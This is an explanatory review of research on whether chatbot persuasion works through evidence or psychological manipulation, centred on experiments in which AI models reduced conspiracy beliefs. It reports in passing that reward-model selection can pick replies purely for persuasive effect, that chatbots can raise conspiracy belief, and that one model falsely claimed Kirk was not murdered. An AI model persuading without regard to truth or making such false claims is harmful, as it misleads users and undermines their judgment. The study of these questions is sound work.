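# Whether language model persuasion works through evidence or through psychological exploitation

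## What separates persuasion by evidence from psychological exploitation?

A large language model is a program that has learned to write from a very large body of text, and a chatbot is a language model set up to hold a conversation. People who talk with a chatbot for a few minutes about immigration policy or a conspiracy theory can somewhat change their opinions, and researchers have proposed competing explanations. One is that the chatbot supplies facts and arguments and people revise their views, as they might after reading a well-researched article. Another is that the chatbot exploits human weaknesses, for example by flattering people, frightening them or playing on a common bias. These explanations call for different remedies. Fact-checking helps if people are persuaded by facts, because the main danger is then that the facts are wrong, but a chatbot that exploits weaknesses could steer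 people without saying anything false.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Researchers commonly use "persuasion" to mean any influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person can, at least in theory, resist. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. The paper defines rational persuasion as providing people with "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair the person's decision-making. Threats of violence are coercion, which belongs to neither category because it leaves no real option to refuse.

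Here, "exploitation" means manipulation, which is changing what someone thinks or does by triggering a bias, an emotion or a vulnerability in a way that bypasses or corrupts their weighing of reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues reserve the word for unfairly taking advantage of a person's circumstances.

Whether a message is rational persuasion depends on the listener as well as the text. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, write that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. Simon (2026), writing for general readers in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. El-Sayed and colleagues consider an argument in technical vocabulary that the listener cannot follow to be manipulation masked as rational persuasion.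 These definitions leave open how much opportunity to inspect is enough, and nobody checks everything a doctor or a newspaper tells them.

### Philosophical accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; last revised March 2026) surveys the main proposals and the objections to each.

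Some accounts hold that manipulation bypasses reason. The standard example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a flashed message makes someone buy a drink without thinking about it. Hardly any influence works that way, and read literally, the account excludes guilt trips and exaggeration, which work through the target's thinking. A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, but this is too broad. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking may give a smoker no new information, and dressing well for an interview gives an employer little evidence about the candidate, yet neither seems manipulative.

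*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) instead defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator targets someone's decision-making vulnerabilities in a way the person is not aware of and could not easily discover. Concealment is central because people who know about an influence can allow for it when they decide, as a shopper does when a salesman praises his own cars. However, nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are often done in plain sight. Susser and colleagues suspect that someone has usually tried to hide the strategy in these cases and failed. That explanation fits some guilt trips, but it is hard to apply to a teenager who openly nags for a new phone.

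A third proposal, from the philosopher Robert Noggle in 1996, is that manipulators try to induce faulty mental states. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Iago manipulates Othello in all these ways, giving him false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and unjustified jealousy. The proposal works well for emotion, since it allows for fear of a real danger. It works less well for nagging and emotional blackmail, which can succeed while the target sees the situation accurately. Some philosophers therefore add pressure short of coercion as a separate form of manipulation. Others, including Shlomo Cohen, have given up on a strict definition and treat manipulation as a matter of degree, with clear cases at either end and no sharp boundary between them.

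Researchers studying chatbots can make progress despite this disagreement, because each account suggests something to test. If influence works by being hidden, telling people about it should weaken it. If it works by inducing false beliefs, researchers should check whether the claims are true. If it bypasses reason altogether, the content of the arguments should hardly matter.

### One vaccine message, argued three ways

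Suppose a chatbot tries to persuade a hesitant parent to have a child vaccinated. It could name a trial and state how many children received the vaccine and how many a placebo, how many in each group fell ill, and how often side effects occurred. The parent can ask questions, look up the trial and decide that the benefit is too small. This is rational persuasion, provided that the chatbot has not picked true figures that mislead, which is called paltering.

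The chatbot could also appeal to fear by describing a child struggling to breathe in intensive care, without giving any figures. The fear is appropriate if the disease is common and often does this, and it draws the parent's attention to something relevant to the decision. It is out of proportion if the disease has almost vanished and the chatbot dwells on one terrible case. Whether the description is manipulative therefore depends on facts about the disease. The wording could be identical in both situations, so a researcher cannot identify manipulation just by counting emotional words in a transcript.

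Finally, the chatbot could present the same kind of figures as in the trial-data version, but invent the trial. El-Sayed and colleagues would classify this as manipulation because it misrepresents information. Susser and colleagues would too, since they treat deception as a special case of manipulation. But the parent still compares two rates and draws a sensible conclusion, just as a parent with genuine data would. Susser and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone gets a partner to clean the house by falsely announcing a visit from the partner's mother. The partner's decision is rational, but it is based on a false belief.

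The question "evidence or exploitation?" conflates how a person reaches a conclusion with whether the material deserved to be believed. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". They give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits while shaming a client about their body.

Chatbots widen the gap because they write so fast. If the chatbot mentions thirty studies in five minutes, most of them real and some not, the parent can follow each statement but has no time to look any of them up. The parent may weigh the content, or may treat the number of studies as a heuristic cue, a surface feature that people use as a shortcut for judging how strong a case is. This suggests a third explanation of why chatbots persuade, which is that people respond to material that looks like evidence but that they cannot check as it arrives.

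### How a persuasion experiment works

One conversation can contain sound data, invented data and an appeal to fear, so readers can't tell from the transcript what changed the person's mind. Researchers run randomized experiments instead. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a typical design. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. A control group gave ratings without having a persuasive conversation.

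The calculation is simple. Say that 2,000 people rate the statement "The government should tax sugary drinks more heavily", and a computer assigns each of them at random to one of two groups of 1,000. (All the numbers in this example are made up.)

- In the persuasion group, average agreement is 45 before the conversation and 57 after it.
- In the control group, average agreement is 45 before and 47 after.

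The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' averages afterwards, 57 − 47 = 10 percentage points (pp). The persuasion group moved 12 points, but 2 of those are not counted as the chatbot's effect because the control group also moved 2 points without anyone trying to persuade it, perhaps because people answer a little differently the second time. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, since on average it gives both groups the same mix of ages, political views and stubbornness. Researchers can use the ratings taken beforehand to correct for small differences that remain by chance. Where the chatbot argues against a statement, they reverse the scale so that a positive number always means movement towards the chatbot's side.

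The meaning of a measured persuasion effect depends on what the control group did. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the control group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, which holds constant the time spent and the experience of talking with a machine. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favoured one side. Their comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, so an effect of a given number of points is not equivalent to one of the same size measured against a neutral chat.

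An average effect also doesn't show how the change was distributed or what caused it. An effect of 10 percentage points could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that a quarter of the people moved forty and the rest didn't move. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) criticizes before-and-after ratings because they show that a belief changed, but not when in the conversation it changed or how. In that study, participants gave a new rating after every chatbot message, and a language model scored each message for logos, pathos and ethos, Aristotle's terms for appeals to logic, emotion and authority.

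Such scores measure what the chatbot wrote. They are weaker evidence of what persuaded the person, because a chatbot adapts to its listener and may give more facts to a receptive listener than to a hostile one. Researchers can get stronger evidence by building several versions of the chatbot and randomly assigning people to them. If the ordinary version had an effect of 10 percentage points and an otherwise similar version without facts had an effect of 3, the facts would account for the other 7 percentage points.

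### Prompting, post-training and reward models

One way researchers produce these versions is prompting, which means giving the model written instructions before the conversation starts, usually out of the participant's sight. In the 2025 experiments summarised in *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the instructions named one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or an emphasis on facts. Prompting leaves the model itself unchanged, so a researcher can switch strategies within seconds.

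Post-training changes a model by training it further after it has learned from bulk text, which shapes how it behaves in conversation. Companies use it to make their chatbots helpful and polite. Researchers can use it to make a model more persuasive, for example by training it to imitate conversations in which an earlier chatbot changed people's minds.

In the 2025 study, the chatbot drafted at least 12 candidate replies for each turn of the conversation. A second model, called a reward model, predicted how much each reply would persuade the person and picked the one it rated most persuasive.

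This selection procedure keeps whatever has worked before, whether facts or flattery. Philosophers have asked whether a machine without human intentions can manipulate anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Klenk answers that manipulation is influencing people while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to them. A reward model that scores replies only by their effect on opinion fits this description closely. By Klenk's standard, the procedure would seem manipulative even if the replies it selected were full of accurate facts, so calling the method manipulative does not show what the listener responded to.

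### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can compare the three explanations by changing one thing about the conversation and measuring how the persuasive effect changes. The table gives the simplest prediction in each case.

| Change to the conversation | If evidence persuades | If exploitation persuades | If the look of evidence persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the facts | Large fall | Little change | Large fall |
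| Disclose the AI's aim | Small fall | Large fall, if the influence depends on being hidden | Small fall, unless people begin to doubt the claims |
| Replace true claims with false ones | Fall, where people can notice the difference | Little change | Little change, if the false claims are equally plausible |
| Add personal data | Rise only if the data reveal which reasons matter to the person | Large rise | Little change |
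| Add emotional or social tactics | Little change, or a fall if they crowd out facts | Large rise | Little change, or a fall if they crowd out claims |

Removing the facts is the clearest way to tell exploitation from the other two explanations, but it cannot separate real evidence from its imitation because it removes both. To separate those, researchers have to vary whether the claims are true while keeping their number and style constant. A sensible person who cannot check a plausible falsehood may accept it, so this test is most informative when participants know something about the subject or have time to look things up. Exploitation also predicts that false claims will persuade nearly as well as true ones, but for a different reason. The philosopher Claudia Mills argues that manipulators use reasons as tools to move people, and that for them a bad reason "can work as well as, or better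 than, a good one".

The prediction that disclosure weakens exploitation is only as reliable as the hidden-influence account behind it. Nagging and peer pressure would still work after disclosure because they were never secret. A modest fall in persuasion after disclosure also wouldn't prove exploitation, because listeners who learn that a chatbot was instructed to argue one side have good reason to trust its selection of facts a little less.

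Persuasion that uses personal data is harder to classify. Personalization means giving the AI information about the person, such as age, politics or personality, so that it can adapt its appeal. Tailoring, a related practice, needs no such information because the chatbot responds to the reasons the person has just given. Susser and colleagues worry that personal data expose each person's particular fears and anxieties. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that the data can equally serve rational persuasion. For example, a chatbot recommending the train over the car could stress speed to a person in a hurry and emissions to someone trying to reduce theirs. If personal data make a chatbot more persuasive, this is therefore evidence of exploitation only if the chatbot used the data to find a weakness.

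Emotional and social tactics include flattery, guilt, fearmongering and statements about what most other people think. If adding them made a chatbot much more persuasive, that would be the most direct sign of exploitation. Even then, some of the added fear might be justified, as with the vaccine message. Results could also be mixed, since a chatbot can inform people and flatter them in the same reply.

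## Can a chatbot talk people out of conspiracy beliefs?

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as a secret plot by powerful people, and psychologists have often treated belief in one as a standard example of resistance to evidence. Popular accounts hold that such beliefs satisfy psychological needs, such as the need to feel in control, certain, secure or different from other people, which gives believers a motive to keep them whatever the facts are. A belief can also mark membership of a group, and people may then engage in motivated reasoning, dismissing counterevidence to protect their place in the group. If these accounts are right, a chatbot that supplies facts should persuade almost no one, and one that played on fear or belonging might do better.

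In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, September 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggested that believers had rarely seen good enough counterevidence. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, and each may rest it on different evidence, so a general rebuttal misses most of any one person's reasons. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues later measured how much these reasons vary. In their study, 112 people discussed the Great Replacement, a supposed plot to replace white Christians, and 60% of the claims offered in support of it were each made by only one person. A language model can answer each of these claims as it comes up.

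### The 2024 experiments

Costello and colleagues ran two main experiments with American adults, using the OpenAI model GPT-4 Turbo. Each had the same basic steps:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory that they found credible, then explained what evidence or events had led them to believe it.
2. The model condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
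3. A computer assigned about 60% of them at random to a debunking conversation, in which the AI argued against their theory. The rest formed the control group and chatted with the AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better companions.
4. For the debunking conversations, the model received the participant's theory, reasons and rating, with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the person to give up the belief. The two sides exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average.
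5. Participants rated the same sentence again.

Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers analysed only people who had described a conspiracy theory and rated it 50 or higher. People chosen for high ratings tend to give slightly lower ones the second time, and comparison with the control group accounts for this.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 percentage points more in the debunking group than in the control group. The paper's headline figure of about 20% is relative to initial belief, which fell by 21% after debunking and by 1% in the control group. About 27% of the debunked participants ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the controls. The effect was 12.3 points in a second, larger experiment that used different wording to ask about conspiracy theories and prevented participants from pasting in text written by another AI. It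 was 11 points in a smaller supplementary study of less attentive participants from the recruitment company Lucid.

These are large effects for a single short conversation, though most believers still stayed on the believing side of the scale. Individual reactions also vary widely. On debunkbot.com, a public site the researchers set up so that anyone could try the chatbot, 61% of the visitors who completed a conversation became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain (Dollman, 2025, *Debunkbot Analysis*). The site had no control group and its visitors were mostly highly educated Democrats, some of whom did not believe the theory to begin with, so the percentages are weak evidence about typical believers.

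### Persistence, firm beliefs and other theories

Costello and colleagues recontacted participants from the first experiment after ten days and after two months. Average belief had not changed detectably since just after the conversation. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

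The needs-based account predicts that facts will fail above all with people whose theory matters to them. Among participants who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was 5.8 points, clearly smaller than the average, though the estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). People who endorsed nearly all of 15 popular conspiracy theories moved by 9.1 points. The conversations also worked on politically charged subjects, with effects of 10.6 points for fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and 11.8 points for COVID-19. These results contradict the claim that facts cannot change committed believers' minds, but they fit the milder claim that attachment to a belief makes it harder to shift.

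Belief in theories that the conversation had not covered also fell. Across the 15 popular theories, average belief fell by 3.1 points after debunking and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Many participants had never believed most of these theories. For those they did believe, the average fell by 9.4 points, compared with 3.3 points in the control group, and a gap of 5.3 points remained after two months. Participants in the second experiment also said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts promoting their theory, although the study recorded only their intentions.

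### Whether the AI's claims were true

A professional fact-checker assessed 128 claims the model made in example conversations, which were chosen to represent the main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false, and found no political slant. It therefore seems unlikely that the model invented much of its evidence. However, the check covered individual claims, so it could have missed paltering, which is the use of true statements to mislead. The model was instructed to win the argument rather than to give a balanced account.

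In about 1.2% of cases, participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret research into mind control. Their belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points, which differed significantly from the result for other theories. This is what one would expect if the chatbot's success depends on having good evidence, but the group was so small that the confidence interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

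### The correction

The results of the 2024 experiments given so far are as first published. In June 2026, *Science* attached an editorial expression of concern to the paper. Journals use these notices to alert readers while they evaluate a problem. The Chinese news portal Sina covered the notice on 13 June in *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026). Phelan, writing on behalf of the journal's publisher in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explained that the rules for excluding participants differed between the paper and the published analysis code, and that an error in merging code had put extra spliced rows into the public dataset. These faults made it hard to reproduce some of the paper's exact numbers.

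The authors investigated the problems themselves and sent *Science* a corrected analysis of the raw data. They said the new results matched the old ones in direction, statistical significance and "substantive size". In Retraction Watch's article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello said that none of the findings or conclusions would change. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who is not one of the authors, said in the same article that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College.

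The public archive *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* has included corrected data since 29 September 2026. The corrected samples are 748 people in the first experiment, down from 774, and 1,346 in the second. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 gave ratings both before and after the conversation. The revised abstract still reports that conspiracy belief fell by about 20%, that the effect persisted after two months, and that it spread to unrelated theories. The archive's description does not include corrected versions of the 16.8 and 12.3 point effects, so those figures remain provisional.

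The correction lowered the number of believers from 2,190 in the original paper to 2,094, a drop of about 4%. By a rough calculation, even if belief had fallen 30 points more in the removed records than in the rest, removing them would lower the average fall by only about 1.3 points. The change could be larger if the correction also replaced some records or altered their values.

### Replications with other theories and models

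Members of the same research group have repeated the experiment with newer models and harder subjects. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) again let participants choose their own theory. Rabb and colleagues recruited 1,224 adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories. *Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues) describes two experiments with nearly 1,800 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) covers experiments on theories about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, each run within days of the shooting.

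The table compares the persuasive effects. In every row, the control group had a conversation with an AI about an unrelated topic.

| Study | Belief | Model | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024, first experiment | Participant's own choice | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8 (before correction) |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024, second experiment | Participant's own choice | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.3 (before correction) |
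| Costello and colleagues, *Just the Facts* | Participant's own choice | GPT-5.2 | 13.1 |
| Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic theories | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.1 |
| Hopkins and colleagues, second experiment | Participant's own claim about election fraud | GPT-4 Turbo | 4.4 |
| Hopkins and colleagues, second experiment | Fraud changed the 2020 result | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.6 |
| Costello and colleagues, shootings | Trump shooting | Gemini Pro 1.5 | 7.0 |
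| Costello and colleagues, shootings | Kirk shooting | Gemini Pro 2.5 | 7.5 |

The antisemitism result is striking because these theories are centuries old and closely tied to prejudice. The conversation worked less well on people with the strongest antisemitic beliefs. It did not change average feelings towards Jews across the sample, but among the 266 people who started with unfavourable views, ratings rose by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group.

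The effect also faded more than in 2024. Rabb and colleagues contacted participants again after about five weeks, and 896 responded. By the researchers' preferred measure, 49% of the original change remained. The debunked group's average belief rating fell from 82 before the conversation to 67 straight after it and was 70 at the follow-up, so most of the fall lasted. The control group's belief had also dropped by then, which accounts for much of the narrowing between the groups.

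Election denial was harder to shift, with effects of about 4 points, compared with 10.6 points for the same subject in the 2024 study. Hopkins and colleagues also recruited through Lucid, whose participants tend to be inattentive, but that cannot be the whole explanation because the supplementary Lucid study in 2024 found an effect of 11 points. The election study's participants were all Republicans, averaged 56 years old, and took part shortly before the 2024 election, when admitting doubt may have felt like helping the other side.

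Republicans can still change such beliefs, however. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that accurate information raised Republicans' confidence in US elections by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings differ. The original 2024 effects were 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations. The gain remained two weeks later, after the election.

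The abstract of *Dialogues on Democracy* also reports that belief fell most among the firmest deniers. The supplementary models mostly do not support the idea that the conversation worked better on these people. Those who begin near 100 have the most room to fall, and their ratings would tend to drop somewhat even without persuasion.

*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a study in the University of Maryland's repository, reports less encouraging results. Most participants finished with views indistinguishable from those they started with, and the chatbot made unsupported claims and drifted from its instructions. An average effect of 4 points can occur even when most people hardly change their views, so this result is closer to that of Hopkins and colleagues than it first appears.

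Debunking one conspiracy theory has not reliably reduced belief in others. Two months after the Trump conversations, a second man was charged with trying to assassinate him. The odds of believing that the truth about this event would be hidden from most people were about half as high among participants who had received the debunking as among controls. But the Kirk conversations did not reduce conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan. General conspiracy beliefs fell by 3.3 points after those conversations, but the drop shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned to the study.

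### Were the facts responsible?

The replications largely rule out the strongest needs-based prediction, that facts cannot weaken a belief someone wants to hold. Conversations full of counterevidence have repeatedly lowered belief in conspiracy theories, including those involving politics and prejudice. Psychological needs could still explain why people adopt conspiracy theories, and why it is harder to talk them out of the ones that matter most to them.

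Even when a conversation weakens a belief, the facts may not be the cause. Costello and colleagues wrote in 2024 that each conversation was "an admixture of rational argumentation and social cues", which made the psychological process hard to confirm. Dollman's own conversation on the public site, about the idea that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, had this mixture. The first three replies opened by praising Dollman's openness, good points and candour. Dollman found the tone "faux-friendly" and the arguments rather general. The best reply of the session came after Dollman asked directly for the single most damaging piece of evidence. A believer who softened after an exchange like this might have been responding to the evidence, the praise or the rare experience of being taken seriously.

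The 2024 paper cites the effect's persistence over two months as a clue that people thought the arguments through. Psychologists commonly distinguish this "central route" to persuasion from a "peripheral route" based on emotion or superficial cues, and they associate the central route with lasting change. The inference is indirect, though, because it relies on a general tendency, and a warm and memorable conversation might also have a lasting influence.

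Rabb and colleagues came closer to a direct test by including a third group, who read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterarguments. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 9.3 points more than this statement did. Both groups knew which answer the researchers approved of, so a wish to please cannot account for most of the effect. But the conversation also differed from the statement in length, personal attention and friendliness, any of which could have contributed.

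The study of the two shootings compared the chatbot with a list of 15 fact-checked points with sources. The chatbot's effect was larger by 5.6 points after the Trump shooting and by 6.5 points after the Kirk shooting, so the list achieved very little. Accurate facts are evidently not enough by themselves. They may need to address the person's own reasons, or the conversation may matter in some other way. Because very little was known about the man who shot at Trump, the model relied less on evidence and more on urging caution while the facts were unclear. Belief still fell, although by about half as much as in most studies of older theories. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered.

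Hopkins and colleagues tested a chatbot that said the election theory was false but was told not to use evidence or reasoning. In the second experiment, this version did not change people's confidence in their own fraud claims, while the version with evidence lowered it by 4.6 points more, which favours the view that evidence persuades people. But on the broader question of whether fraud had changed the 2020 result, the two versions differed by only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. They also ran on different models, GPT-4o without evidence and GPT-4 Turbo with it, so evidence was not the only difference between them. In the first experiment, a version that fitted its arguments to each person's values did no better than one that concentrated on their evidence.

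Deference to a machine seems less likely to explain the effect, since *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that it persists when people think they are talking to a human. It is harder to rule out that people are persuaded by material that merely looks like evidence, especially since Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that chatbots can also raise belief in conspiracy theories. The 2024 experiments compared a complete debunking conversation with an unrelated one, so they could not show which parts of the debunking conversation mattered. The same researchers later tested this in *Just the Facts* by removing one feature at a time.

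## Which parts of the conversation can be removed without losing the effect?

In the main experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to one of eight versions of a conversation with GPT-4. The standard version closely copied the 2024 debunking conversation, and each of the others changed one feature.

| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
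|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | Instructions asked the AI for accurate information, not persuasion | 11.6 |
| Short | Instructions asked for replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants expected a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Aim disclosed | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Broader statement | The belief that participants rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
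| Early rating | Participants rated their belief before explaining their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | Instructions banned evidence and reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the no-facts version did clearly worse than the standard one. This experiment had no control group, so the figures are changes from before the conversation to after it. Most versions had about 130 participants, so the comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the fall in the standard version. The results show that a large effect does not depend on any of the other features, but some could still contribute a few points.

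### Removing the facts

The no-facts instructions required the model to persuade people without counterevidence, alternative explanations or any other kind of reasoning, while making clear that it considered the theory false. The model made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It told stories and drew analogies instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it acknowledged the feelings behind the belief and asked participants to think about the people affected, such as the victims of 9/11.

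This result counts against the exploitation account, because conversations with more emotional content and just as much rapport persuaded people far less. However, the model was not instructed to frighten people or look for personal weaknesses, so the experiment does not show that a model using those tactics would fail. The instructions also banned both facts and reasoning, so the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

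In the 2025 version of the paper, Costello and colleagues reported that the no-facts conversation had no effect. In the current version, they report a statistically significant fall in belief of 3.8 points. In a second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic. Subtracting this leaves roughly 2 points attributable to the stories and appeals to feeling, although the two experiments used different participants and models.

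### Tracing the effect through the transcripts

Costello and colleagues also carried out a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. GPT-4o rated each opening message on 16 persuasion strategies, and the researchers combined these into five groups: facts and evidence, sources and experts, rapport, stories, and appeals to harm and empathy. They then made two estimates for each group:

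1. How much did the instructions change the model's use of the strategy?
2. Among people whose chatbot had the same instructions, how much more did belief fall when the model used the strategy more?

Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that seems to pass through that strategy. When facts and evidence scored one standard deviation higher, belief fell by 4.9 more points. The figure for sources and experts was 3.2 points. The other three groups had no detectable relationship with belief change.

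By this method, the lack of facts and evidence reduced the no-facts version's effect by about 11 points. But that version's effect was only about 7 points smaller than the standard version's, so the estimate can be right only if something else about the no-facts version offset part of that reduction. The analysis supports the general conclusion that facts mattered, but not the exact figure of 11 points.

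Mediation analysis is weaker evidence than the removal experiment because, among people whose chatbots had the same instructions, the number of facts each person received was not randomly assigned. People who made specific claims may have received more specific rebuttals, and they may also have been easier to persuade. The removal experiment avoids this problem through random assignment.

The 2025 paper identified reasoning as the only strategy with a significant role, whereas the current version adds citing sources and experts. A citation can be real evidence, but it may only be a sign of authority to someone who doesn't look it up. When participants explained why they were persuaded, they overwhelmingly credited facts and logic. That is consistent with the other results, but people don't always know what changed their minds, and most would be reluctant to credit flattery.

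### Friendliness, length and dialogue

Opening messages in the inform-only version scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on rapport than the standard ones and about the same on facts and evidence, yet belief fell just as much. The praise that Dollman found "faux-friendly" therefore seems unnecessary for a large effect.

The short version used about half as many words as the standard one and made 18 factual claims per conversation instead of 26. It was at least as effective, so people evidently did not need all the information. Costello and colleagues suggest that finding the right counterevidence may matter more than supplying a lot of it.

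Their second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether the back-and-forth was necessary. One group had the usual three rounds of conversation, and another read a single message responding to the reasons they had given for their belief. The full conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points relative to the control group, and the single message lowered it by 10.3. The single message kept about 79% of the effect (95% interval 58% to 101%), so the rest of the conversation may add nothing or as much as about 42% of the effect.

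The single message was still tailored to the person, while the list of facts in the study of the two shootings was the same for everyone and had little effect. This suggests that tailoring matters, but the list also did not argue against anyone's theory, so tailoring may not explain the whole difference.

Tailoring may matter less for ordinary political questions. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message about controversial US issues. This may be because many people share the same few arguments about a well-known policy, whereas conspiracy believers often have unusual reasons that a generic message would not address.

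### Facts in election campaigns

A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so facts can weaken it. Choosing a candidate also depends on values and party loyalty, which leaves more room for other kinds of persuasion. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates, then compared the groups. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

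Science in Poland reported that in the US, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Whether the conversations focused on policies or on the candidates' personalities made no significant difference to how people said they would vote. The effect was nearly three times as large among more than 1,500 Canadians who took part in the week before their election. That effect dropped by more than half when the researchers barred the Canadian chatbots from using facts and data.

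The results for voting intentions are less consistent. The share of participants who intended to vote for the Canadian Conservative Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after they talked with the ordinary chatbot that supported him, but by only 2.5 points after they talked with the no-facts version. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions of the chatbot that supported his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney.

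The researchers also surveyed more than 2,100 Poles, and again found no significant difference between versions in first-round voting intentions. Facts may still have made a difference in Poland, because voting intention is a coarse measure. A person can warm to a candidate by ten points and still plan to vote for someone else. Costello and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, say the model was dramatically less persuasive without facts in both countries.

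Lin and colleagues examined the transcripts and concluded that the models relied on relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques, although some of the claims were inaccurate. The Canadian no-facts experiment is better evidence than the transcripts that factual claims caused much of the persuasion, and it extends the finding beyond conspiracy theories.

### Changing the messenger

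In the 955-person study *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, describing the model as an "expert" instead of an AI did not significantly change how much it reduced participants' beliefs, and neither did having it write in a human-like style. The study varied the label to test whether people accept a chatbot's facts because they think a machine has no political agenda. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported ideas, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5.

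The researchers never said that the expert was human. Among participants who saw the expert label, 45% later described their partner in clearly human terms, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding the participants who suspected an AI did not change the result.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues expected an AI label to work better than a human one but found the opposite. Their 554 British and American participants had negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Some knew they were talking with an AI, while others thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers added delays and spelling mistakes to make the human identities believable. A control group discussed the fire service.

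The persuasive effect was 7.9 points when the partner was labeled an AI and 13.8 when labeled a human. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, and those who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more. But the gap may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. By a rough calculation, if none of them had changed their minds, including them would lower the average fall in the human-label group from about 13 points to 9, close to the AI group's 7.

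Several differences between the two studies could explain why only one found an effect of the label. Ballot and colleagues point out that people may be warier of AI when their own health is at stake, and that public opinion of chatbots may have worsened between the two studies. The human was also an "expert" in one study and a student in the other, and people may see an expert as having a professional position to defend and a student as an open-minded outsider.

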